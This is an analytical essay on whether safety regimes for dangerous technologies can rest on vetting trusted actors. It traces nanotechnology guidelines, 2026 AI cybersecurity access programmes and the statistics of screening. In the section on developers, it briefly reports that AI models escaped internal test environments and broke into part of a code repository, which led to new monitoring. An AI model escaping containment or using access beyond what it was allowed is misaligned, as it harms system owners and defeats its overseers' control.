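# Trusted developers and malicious outsiders: can technology safety rest on sorting actors?

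## What does it mean to divide actors into trusted developers and malicious outsiders?

Societies control many dangerous technologies partly by controlling who may handle them. A quarry needs a licence to buy explosives, and export controls keep nuclear equipment from some countries but not others. A safety regime (the rules, institutions and checks that govern a dangerous technology) can use this practice as one safeguard among several or as the main one. When it is the main safeguard, the regime gives one group, the responsible developers, access to the technology and wide discretion over its use, and spends most of its effort on keeping outsiders away. People have proposed such regimes for nanotechnology and, more recently, for artificial intelligence, where companies now give vetted users capabilities that they withhold from the public.

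### Where a threat model locates danger

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what route, and which defences its author takes for granted. *Security II*, a Cambridge computer science course (Stajano and Kuhn, 2015), teaches that the engineer draws up the threat model first, then formulates a policy, and then designs mechanisms to enforce the policy. Anything left out of the threat model will therefore be missing from the policy and the mechanisms too. If it omits bank managers, for example, no mechanism will stop a dishonest one.

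Rules for explosives can follow from three kinds of threat model. An actor-based model locates the danger in certain people or organisations, so the natural rule is to license buyers after checking their identity, record and purpose. A capability-based model starts from what the material can do, so the rules tighten with the type and quantity of explosive, whoever holds it. A model based on actions or conditions starts from what people do with the material and in what circumstances. Ross Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, gives a rule of this kind, which is not to put explosives and detonators in the same truck. The rule applies to honest drivers and terrorists alike, and it prevents a sort of explosion that no check on the driver's background could prevent. Anderson defines security engineering as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance",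 whereas actor-based models deal mostly with malice.

There is still a good argument for sorting actors. In *Who is the Opponent?*, Anderson argues that nobody can protect a complex system against every possible threat and still expect it to do useful work at a reasonable cost, so engineers have to identify the likely opponents. He wants them to assess those opponents' capabilities and motives, and to consider how certain that assessment is and how it might change over the system's lifetime. His list starts with governments acting for reasons of state, including the United States and its allies, followed by criminals after money, researchers who hunt for vulnerabilities, and people with personal reasons, such as stalkers. He adds that a typical firm has to worry about dishonest insiders as well as external fraudsters.

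No actor in that catalogue is permanently exempt from being considered an opponent. Dividing actors into trusted developers and malicious outsiders is thus a special and rather bold actor-based threat model, because it excludes one group from the list of opponents and then gives that group the most dangerous tools.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In everyday English, a "trusted friend" usually means a friend who deserves trust. A post on the blog Financial Cryptography describes how the word shifts between meaning someone people already rely on and someone they would be right to rely on. Anderson separates these senses using definitions from the US National Security Agency, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail.

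A clerk at a bank branch is trusted simply because the clerk can move customers' money and the bank would lose money if the clerk were dishonest. A trusted clerk may not be trustworthy. Anderson reports that banks fire about one per cent of their branch staff each year, mostly for petty dishonesty, and that the average theft is only a few thousand dollars. At that rate, a branch with twenty employees dismisses someone about once every five years, and everyone dismissed had passed whatever checks the bank made before hiring them.

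Banks use bookkeeping and other controls to limit theft by their own staff. Each debit must match a credit elsewhere, so staff can move money within the bank but can't create it. Large transfers typically need authorisation from two people. Alarms flag unusual volumes or patterns of transactions, and staff must take regular holidays with no access to the bank's systems. These controls don't depend on judging a clerk's character, and they limit the losses if the bank misjudges it. A bank can also absorb the loss of a few thousand dollars, and it has enough thefts to estimate roughly how often its hiring goes wrong. A regime for a catastrophic technology may have neither advantage.

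When a regime grants an actor access, that actor becomes trusted in the engineer's sense. Anyone who calls the actor a "responsible developer" is also claiming that the actor is trustworthy, and the grant of access is no evidence of that.

### The nanotechnology debate

From the mid-1980s a small community of engineers, lawyers and futurists tried to work out safety rules for molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology in which tiny machines would build products of any size with molecular precision. They wrote down most of their reasoning, so the debate shows how people come to divide actors into trusted developers and malicious outsiders. It can't show how well that division works, because no such machine existed at the time.

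Early fears about self-replicating machines were about accidents. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a 1986 warning by Eric Drexler, the field's leading theorist. He imagined artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen, copy themselves quickly and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, and he concluded that the world could not risk certain kinds of accidents with such machines.

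By 1991, the main worry had become people. *Unbounding the Future* (Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, 1991) called abuse the chief danger in its chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, and gave an engineering reason. Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had pointed out that a self-copying machine that makes all its parts from natural compounds is harder to design and less economical than one that receives its parts in a factory. The book compared such a machine to a car that forages for fuel in the forest. Nobody would build that car by accident, because it would take a long research effort aimed at exactly that result. From this engineering premise, the book drew a conclusion about motives, that if a replicator able to live in the wild ever appeared, somebody must have wanted it.

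The remedies that Drexler and colleagues proposed hardly depend on sorting actors. A researcher could build anything inside a sealed microscopic laboratory, even something deliberately dangerous, because only information could leave it. They noted that a few cubic microns can hold millions of components, and that a centimetre of wall around a device that small is like kilometres of wall around a person. Someone in Texas could run experiments over a network in a laboratory in Maine. Outside the laboratories, people could make only designs that had passed an inspection, using special-purpose machines that could not copy themselves. Merkle would have applied special regulation only to self-replication and thought that ordinary laws would be enough for everything else.

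The line at self-replication is a capability rule, and the sealed wall is a condition that applies to every researcher. The scheme still requires some trust, but in the laboratory's operator, who must guarantee to regulators that only information gets out, and in the inspectors, who must judge the products correctly. A weapon design is also information, so the scheme depends on nobody outside the laboratory having a general-purpose machine that could build the weapon.

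Guidelines that grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 introduced explicit sorting of actors. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored the workshop. Participants included Drexler, Merkle and Christine Peterson. Version 3.7 of the guidelines, which the Foresight Institute published in 2000, still consists mostly of rules about capabilities and conditions. For example, replicators must not be capable of copying themselves in a natural environment, and replicating systems should leave audit trails. But one principle would restrict the means of development, whenever possible, to "responsible actors that have agreed to use the Guidelines", though not finished products that satisfied the guidelines. The principle gives no test of responsibility beyond the agreement itself, so an actor could meet much of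 the requirement by promising to use the guidelines.

The attacks of September 2001 made the malicious outsider a more concrete figure. Carroll (2001), in *Nanotech's Dark Side Debated in the Aftershock of Sept. 11*, reported that researchers were reconsidering deliberate abuse. Peterson told him that most of them had at first worried more about accidents, although she had co-written the 1991 book that ranked abuse higher. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, who had already imagined in 1995 "five smart guys from Somalia" turning the world upside down with nanotechnology. Reynolds, a law professor who had taken part in the Monterey workshop, held that the real problem was abuse, not accidents.

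Jacobstein (2006) stated the division most clearly, in version 6 of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*. He was writing about non-autonomous replicating systems, which lack something they need to copy themselves, such as an on-board set of instructions. He thought responsible organisations with appropriate quality control could make these systems "arbitrarily safe to operate". The danger he saw was that terrorists or "non state entities" could, with considerable difficulty, engineer them into autonomous replicators and, in the worst case, a weapon of mass destruction.

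The safety features that Jacobstein describes are properties of the machine. One design receives its manufacturing instructions by encrypted broadcast and stores none on board; another depends on a substance that does not occur in nature. Each stops working when the instructions or the substance stop arriving, whoever owns it. To call the owner "responsible" is to predict that the organisation will build these controls in, keep them working, and not remove them when they become expensive.

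### Doubts in the same texts

The people who drew the division also gave reasons to distrust it. Jacobstein wanted international rules that would leave "responsible members of the community" free to do peaceful and defensive work, but he conceded that agreeing on who those members are posed obvious difficulties. He also observed that the treaty against biological weapons "was being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry", evidently a reference to the Soviet Union's secret programme. He used the example to show that bans can be broken, but it is also evidence against sorting actors, since the violator was a state that had signed the treaty and would normally count as a responsible member.

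In 1991, Drexler and colleagues wrote that terrorism was no immediate concern because no terrorist had yet destroyed a city, while governments had used nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and chemical weapons on the Kurds in Iraq. They wanted policy to weigh private abuse of the technology against abuse by government, and wrote that the people who carry out surveillance "often aren't very well watched". Reynolds judged that licensing only dependable professionals to work with the riskiest devices would give incomplete protection at best. He expected determined offenders to get around the restrictions as they do with explosives, through substitutes, theft, bribery and blackmail.

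The division persisted mostly because the alternatives looked worse. *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (National Academies, 2004) summarises a 2000 essay by Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who saw the danger in the replicators themselves, which might run wild and consume all living matter. He wanted researchers to give up some lines of work altogether. The Foresight Institute replied that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective leaves development to the 0.01 per cent who evade it. Reynolds put the figure at 99.999 per cent and added that rogue states would then hold a monopoly while everybody else lacked countermeasures.

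That is a serious objection to bans, but it also applies to sorting. A regime that judges 99.99 per cent of applicants correctly still gives the tools to some of the wrong people. Advocates of sorting have to answer that the trusted majority would hold the technology too and could build defences with it. Reynolds told Carroll much the same, that the best defence against misuse is good nanotechnology. This argument depends on defence keeping up with attack, and Jacobstein acknowledged that it might not, because skilled attackers could reprogram a protective "immune system" to attack itself.

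The advocates also had a precedent in the US National Institutes of Health's rules for research on recombinant DNA. Private laboratories submitted their work for review although no law required it, and Reynolds called the regime the single most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century. But it is weaker support for trusting professionals than it seems. Reynolds himself said the early fears were generally overblown, so a laboratory that cheated would probably have done little damage. The rules also relied on containment, through precautions against escape and the use of organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. Because these measures restricted the experiments, their success is little evidence that the reviewers could have identified a dangerous scientist.

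### Five assumptions

A regime that relies mainly on separating trusted developers from malicious outsiders can work only if all of the following are true, or close enough to true.

1. Malice is the main source of harm. Most of the serious harm from the technology comes from people who intend it, and those people are outsiders.
2. The regime can tell actors apart beforehand. A check made before access picks out those who would later cause serious harm, and it misses so few that the regime can survive the misses.
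3. The label stays true over time. An actor that passes the check remains as safe as it was on that day, at least until somebody checks again.
4. Trusted parties report truthfully. A trusted party that learns of a danger or a failure tells those who need to know, fully and in time for them to act, even when the news hurts it.
5. Whoever assigns the labels is reliable. The assigner holds allies, rivals and itself to the same criteria, and withdraws the label when the evidence turns.

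The assumption about malice would fail if well-meaning, licensed organisations had caused a large share of the worst harm, or if much of the deliberate harm had come from inside the trusted group. The examples that Drexler and colleagues gave in 1991 point towards insiders, since governments used the bombs and the gas. They discounted accidents because a dangerous replicator is a poor tool. That argument doesn't apply to a technology whose most dangerous version is also its most useful, because people will build that version for ordinary reasons.

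How many wrongly trusted people a regime can tolerate depends on how much harm one of them can do. A bank tolerates about one dismissal per hundred branch staff each year. The Foresight Institute treated one evader in ten thousand as enough to defeat a ban, a standard a hundred times stricter. The bank's rate shouldn't be applied to nanotechnology laboratories, because petty theft is different from weapon-building. Still, anyone who rejects bans because a few people would evade them should also estimate how often sorting actors would fail. The assumption that actors can be sorted is wrong if those who went on to do harm looked much like those who did not when they were checked.

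Labels can become outdated in either direction. Reynolds reprints the story of a prominent scientist who had been an important figure in the wartime atomic bomb project and had left the atomic programme by 1948. In 1953 he wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that calculations in his own laboratory had produced results that would be highly classified inside the programme, and he asked for an approved safe to keep them in. The request caused turmoil at the Commission. He had no clearance and officials regarded him as "unclearable", so the law forbade him to possess his own results. He had kept his knowledge after his standing changed. It is more dangerous when an approved actor keeps its access after coming under new ownership, running short of money or giving in to blackmail. Such cases would refute the assumption if they were common or grave enough between checks.

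Truthful reporting is harder to test, because a successful lie leaves no record. Not every failure to inform counts against it, since a party may not have known about a danger, or may have reported late because it was slow or unsure. Evidence of concealment has to show that the party knew, that a regulator, a partner or the public needed or was owed the information, and that the party withheld or falsified it. The 2006 version of Jacobstein's guidelines shows how easily a regime can come to take honesty for granted, because it has professionals, companies and governments score their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein did expect "trust, but verify" to grow in importance, and he suggested that random inspections might one day back up the scores. Without such inspections, a dishonest 5 looks the same as an honest one. The other assumptions also depend on truthful reporting, since much of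 what outsiders know about accidents and misconduct inside trusted organisations comes from those organisations. A short list of reported failures may therefore mean either that failures are rare or that few of them are reported.

Jacobstein left the monitoring of defence applications mainly to government agencies, which would put states in charge of judging their own weapons work. Reynolds worried about a military monopoly for a related reason: officials who controlled cures for cancer or old age could offer them to political supporters. Trust in whoever labels the actors would be misplaced if access depended more on alliances, commercial interest or political favour than on conduct, or if the labellers exempted their own laboratories from the checks they imposed on others.

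## Why do AI safety proposals sort actors, and how do they do it?

In AI, developers do most of the sorting, and they have taken it furthest in cybersecurity. A model that can find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) can help someone break into a system or repair it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable models, each ran a programme that vetted customers before giving them access to the strongest of these abilities. Unlike the nanotechnologists, these companies are sorting the users of a technology that already exists, so they can point to results.

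### The case for sorting

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find the vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may intend to fix the code, or may have copied it from a company they plan to rob, and the request reads the same either way. If the model has only the request to go on, it can't help the honest programmer without also helping the thief. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had therefore got in the way of legitimate security work.

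Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a more general version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that safety depends largely on the context in which people use a model, and that the model often lacks that context. A phishing email, for example, might warn someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to click a link. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the harm lies in the linked web page, which the model writing the email has no access to. The only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

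If a request does not reveal its purpose, a company that wants to know it has to look at other evidence, such as the customer's identity, employer and past behaviour. This step comes more from advocates of sorting than from Narayanan and Kapoor, who wanted most defences to sit where attacks arrive, in email scanners for example. They did see an advantage in models that a company keeps under its own control, because the company can review an account's whole history and infer more about intent from hundreds of queries than from one. The prospect of losing the account or facing prosecution might also deter some people. But they added that developers had published too little to show how well such monitoring works.

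Advocates also point to the benefits that would be lost if companies refused everybody access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the company's access programme, describes flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview found. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have since fixed both. If Anthropic had let nobody use the model, the flaws would have remained until somebody else found them, possibly an attacker.

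A company can also hold a known customer to account. The contract for OpenAI's programme requires customers to give true information about themselves, report any material change to it, and tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect that someone is misusing their access. If a third party makes OpenAI pay for damage caused by a customer's breach of the terms, the customer must cover the cost, without the usual limits on its liability. This protects OpenAI more directly than it protects any victim, but it gives the customer a strong reason to supervise its own staff. OpenAI could not enforce these terms against an anonymous user.

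Anthropic's main argument was that defenders who get a capable model first can repair their software before attackers get a similar one. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. On this view, sorting only has to keep attackers out until defenders have repaired their software, which is much easier than keeping them out permanently. The argument holds only until attackers get similar models, and it depends on how fast people can repair software as well as on how fast a model can find flaws.

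The programmes put two older ideas into practice: structured access and customer identification. Under structured access, a developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through a service, so it can watch for misuse and cut people off. A developer that publishes the model can do neither, since it can't recall the copies. Customer identification comes from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to find out who their customers are. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) uses the banks' abbreviation.

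Anthropic has since developed a stricter form of structured access, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers of certain security products receive a finished result, such as a patch (a repair to the code), while the model runs in the background on a fixed task. This limits capability more than it sorts people, because customers who can't give the model instructions have no way to ask it for a weapon.

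### How customers get access

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and announced in April that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants describe their organisation and the security work they want to do, and they show a government-issued ID. OpenAI said in June that it then considers their identity, the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion probably favours large and well-connected applicants, and it has little to do with whether they are safe.

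OpenAI lets customers do more with its models in steps, as they pass stricter checks. In June, ordinary customers had GPT-5.5 with its standard restrictions. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for tasks such as analysing malware. Customers who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission could use a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, after stronger checks. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that by August OpenAI had Blue and Red tiers, with Red for this offensive testing. The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went to a small group of Red customers on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

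Automated programs called classifiers check customers' activity for signs of misuse as they work. Approved customers may not resell their access, and they do not automatically get "zero data retention", under which OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. OpenAI doesn't expect the vetting to stop all misuse and presents it as one safeguard among several.

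Anthropic began with a much shorter list. It launched Project Glasswing in April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June it added about 150 more. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The potential harm from an attack shows how badly a partner needs protection, but it isn't evidence that the partner will use the model safely. Anthropic did also require new members to meet its security standards.

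On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme with three tiers, which it sets out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
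| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits (working code that uses a flaw) | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals who want Defense Access show photo identification and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their registration details. For Red Team Access, a testing firm normally needs proof of standing, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if its registration is at least a year old, it advertises its testing services publicly, and it has two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Red Team applicants also attest that they run background checks and use devices the organisation controls. Anthropic reviews applications for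 Specialized Access together with the US government.

Some limits apply at every tier, such as the bans on extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic stores customers' data to help it catch misuse, but organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally without any data retention, so there is no stored record to check later. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

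Many of these rules do not sort actors. Customers with Defense Access, for instance, must replace the keys that connect their software to the model at least every seven days. That limits the damage from a stolen key even when the customer is honest.

### What the programmes have found and fixed

Anthropic (2026) has published the most detailed figures, in its *Project Glasswing* update on a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75.

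The model was finding flaws much faster than people could repair them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected the number of patches to rise, because the software industry usually allows 90 days to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it. Still, the figures weaken the argument about time, because a head start helps defenders much less if it ends while reports are still waiting to be handled.

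Glasswing's partners reported far larger numbers, with at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic took the number from a survey of partners and thought the true impact was at least five times higher, since only some had supplied data. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) put the number of organisations at 33. It also reported more than 9,300 patches and about 135,000 vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own findings. There was roughly one patch for every fifteen vulnerabilities, although one patch can fix several.

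Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, has tracked the open-source work more sceptically. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he noted that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. It had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes since early September. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low in severity. Two months earlier, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity had compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

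Garrity called the number of fixes a staggering failure, which seems too harsh. The 37,966 findings include many that nobody has checked yet, and the ledger leaves out repairs that partners made to their own software. Garrity had also traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. By the end of November, Anthropic's count had reached 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 (about 12 per cent) confirmed as patched, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

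His complaint about the bookkeeping is stronger. In September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings while its ledger showed 202, and outsiders had no way to reconcile them. The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar objection in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writing that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since a published description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But outsiders can therefore check the programme's results only after the repairs, most of which have not happened.

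OpenAI's results are harder to measure. The company credited its scanning tool, Codex Security, with helping to fix more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities by April, but that is OpenAI's own count, and the tool is separate from the vetting programme. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports better evidence from public bodies in Europe. Two EU cybersecurity bodies reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models, and maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in router software made by MikroTik, then confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed. Six is a small number, but a body other than OpenAI checked the results, and the benefit was immediate.

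### How widely to grant access

None of these counts can show how much the restrictions helped, because neither company released an unrestricted version for comparison. So the counts could not settle the dispute that began between the companies in April 2026.

OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to verify people by clear criteria, increasingly automatically, and admit as many legitimate defenders as possible. Later that month it opened its programme to vetted agencies at every level of American government. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that protection should not go only to "the biggest fanciest companies that can afford to pay for it". A small town's water utility also has software to defend, and attackers know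 it has fewer people to do so.

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards good enough to prevent people from misusing a model like Mythos Preview and potentially causing severe harm. OpenAI had written in April that its safeguards were sufficient for the broad release of its current models, although it kept tighter limits on versions it had trained to refuse less often. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because they concern different models. Much of the dispute was about how dangerous the models were and how well the safeguards worked, and only the developers had most of the evidence on either question.

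Their practices soon moved closer together, and by November the companies differed mainly over how quickly to widen access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic was working on a formal system for granting it. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. By October individuals could apply for its Defense tier and hope for an answer in two days. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers at first.

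Some security researchers with wider access told TechCrunch that the limits on OpenAI's Blue tier still put them at a disadvantage against attackers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Attackers can download other developers' models and strip out the guardrails. This is the old objection that bans disarm the people who obey them, and it applies to any tier that withholds something attackers can get elsewhere.

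### Where the developer stands

Baker also told Gold that OpenAI did not think it should be the only one to decide who gets its tools. But its contract leaves the decision to OpenAI's sole discretion, and Anthropic's programme does much the same. Each developer writes the criteria, judges the applicants, monitors what they do and can cut them off. Each also uses its own models before the public can.

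That internal use can be as sensitive as anything a customer does. In October, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had combined flaws in widely used software into five working attack chains (Kumari, *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*). In one, loading a malicious web page in Chrome was enough to start another program on the user's computer. Another bypassed an Android phone's lock screen. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Of those vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown.

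Both companies reported flaws to the people who could fix them, as responsible researchers do. But until the fixes arrived, some of their employees had the means to break into a great many computers, and everyone else relied on the companies' internal controls. Anthropic makes Red Team customers attest to background checks, controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic, but its published conditions for the programme include no matching attestation about its own staff. OpenAI's contract requires customers to report suspected misuse to OpenAI but does not require OpenAI to report its own misuse to anyone. The companies may well have strict rules for their employees, but these programmes give outsiders no way to check them.

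Under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models instead of people. It rated GPT-5.4 "High" for cyber capability and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical". Such a rating could justify limits on OpenAI's own staff as readily as on customers. But OpenAI assigns the rating itself, and its leaders have a commercial interest in the result. The terms of the access programme give no outsider the power to overrule them.

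Threat models have begun to include the developer's own models as possible insiders. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from internal test environments and broke into part of a major online code repository, according to a CyberScoop report relayed by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI then used a simulation of the incident in training GPT-6 Cyber, added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model, and made it check in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. These measures guard against a model that exceeds its instructions, but they offer little protection against an executive or engineer who gives it harmful ones, because the model checks in with the company they work for.

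Outsiders have some part in the programmes. OpenAI announced in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that it had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to government evaluators in the United States and Britain to test the model's capabilities and safeguards. Their remit did not include OpenAI's own conduct. Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. Six months later it expanded the programme under its own management, with the US government helping to vet only the highest tier.

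## How well can vetting tell safe actors from dangerous ones?

Any check that comes before access, such as the ones AI companies run on their cybersecurity customers, can reject someone who would never have done harm (a false positive) or approve someone dangerous (a false negative). Making the same check stricter produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. The number of each also depends on how good the check is and on the base rate, the share of applicants who are dangerous.

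### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily changes while someone answers questions. An examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The Council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the research supported. It calculated the results for a sensitive setting, which catches most of the spies, and for a lenient one, which clears most of the loyal employees. The last two rows of this table follow from its figures.

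| | Sensitive setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are loyal | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

On either setting, almost everyone who fails is innocent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why:

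odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance that a spy fails ÷ chance that a loyal employee fails)

Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. On the sensitive setting, 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of loyal employees fail, so failing multiplies the odds by five, to about 1 to 200. An employee who fails is still almost certainly loyal.

By the same rule, passing the test on the sensitive setting cuts the odds that someone is dangerous by about three quarters. Passing on the lenient setting cuts them by only a fifth, so an official who relies on that result knows hardly more than before the test.

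Percentages of correct results hide this. The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but an agency that approved everybody without a polygraph would be right about 99.9 per cent of them and still miss all ten spies.

### How the stakes change the choice

For a regime that grants access, the two most important results are the share of rejected people who are innocent, which measures unfairness and lost talent, and the number of dangerous people it approves, which measures the threat that remains after vetting.

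Suppose that each approved spy has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With two approved spies, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 per cent, and with eight it is 57 per cent. Approving thousands of loyal people alongside them does not reduce that chance. The danger also grows with the size of the programme. If the agency had 100,000 employees and the same proportion of spies, it would approve 20 spies at the sensitive setting, and the chance of a catastrophe would be about 88 per cent.

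Now suppose that the ten are petty thieves applying to a bank, and that each would steal $5,000. Moving from the lenient to the sensitive setting keeps out six more thieves and saves the bank $30,000, but it also turns away 1,559 more honest applicants, about 260 for every extra thief. That is a bad trade for a bank, which can absorb small thefts and dismiss each thief after the first one. Whoever controls access to a catastrophic technology might well accept 260 wrongful rejections to keep out one more attacker, but they would still have approved two attackers, and they might not get the chance to learn from the first attack.

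Limiting how many people hold the most dangerous access can therefore help more than improving the test. The US Department of Energy cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. On the Council's assumptions, the sensitive setting would wrongly fail about 400 loyal people if 2,500 employees were tested, compared with about 3,200 if 20,000 were. Testing fewer people reduces false accusations, but it reduces the danger only if fewer people can also reach the worst secrets.

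A regime could also add a different test and approve only people who pass both. If the tests were independent and each as good as the polygraph on its sensitive setting, it could expect to approve 0.4 spies instead of two, but it would also reject about 2,940 loyal employees. If it rejected only people who failed both, it would wrongly reject about 256 but could expect to approve 3.6 spies. Doctors reduce this trade-off by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Two checks on the same person are also unlikely to be independent, since a spy with a good cover story may pass both.

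Other kinds of vetting may be more or less accurate than the polygraph, but few regimes can find out, because they have too few known attackers to measure how many their checks miss. Even for the polygraph, nearly all the evidence came from studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examiner asks about one known event. Vetting must predict future conduct, which is harder. The Council asked, for example, whether past drug use, or lying about it, predicts future spying. It also warned that serious spies have the strongest reason to learn how to beat the polygraph.

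### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five of them died. The notes included the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great", as though a foreign terrorist had written them. After a seven-year investigation, the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Prosecutors believed he feared the end of the vaccine programme he had spent his career on, and the attacks did revive it.

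Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no jury weighed the evidence. Some of it was weaker than the Department claimed. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found that the spores could have come from a flask Ivins kept, but that the genetic tests did not prove it because some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. The reviewers also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the sender needed, and they took no view on anyone's guilt.

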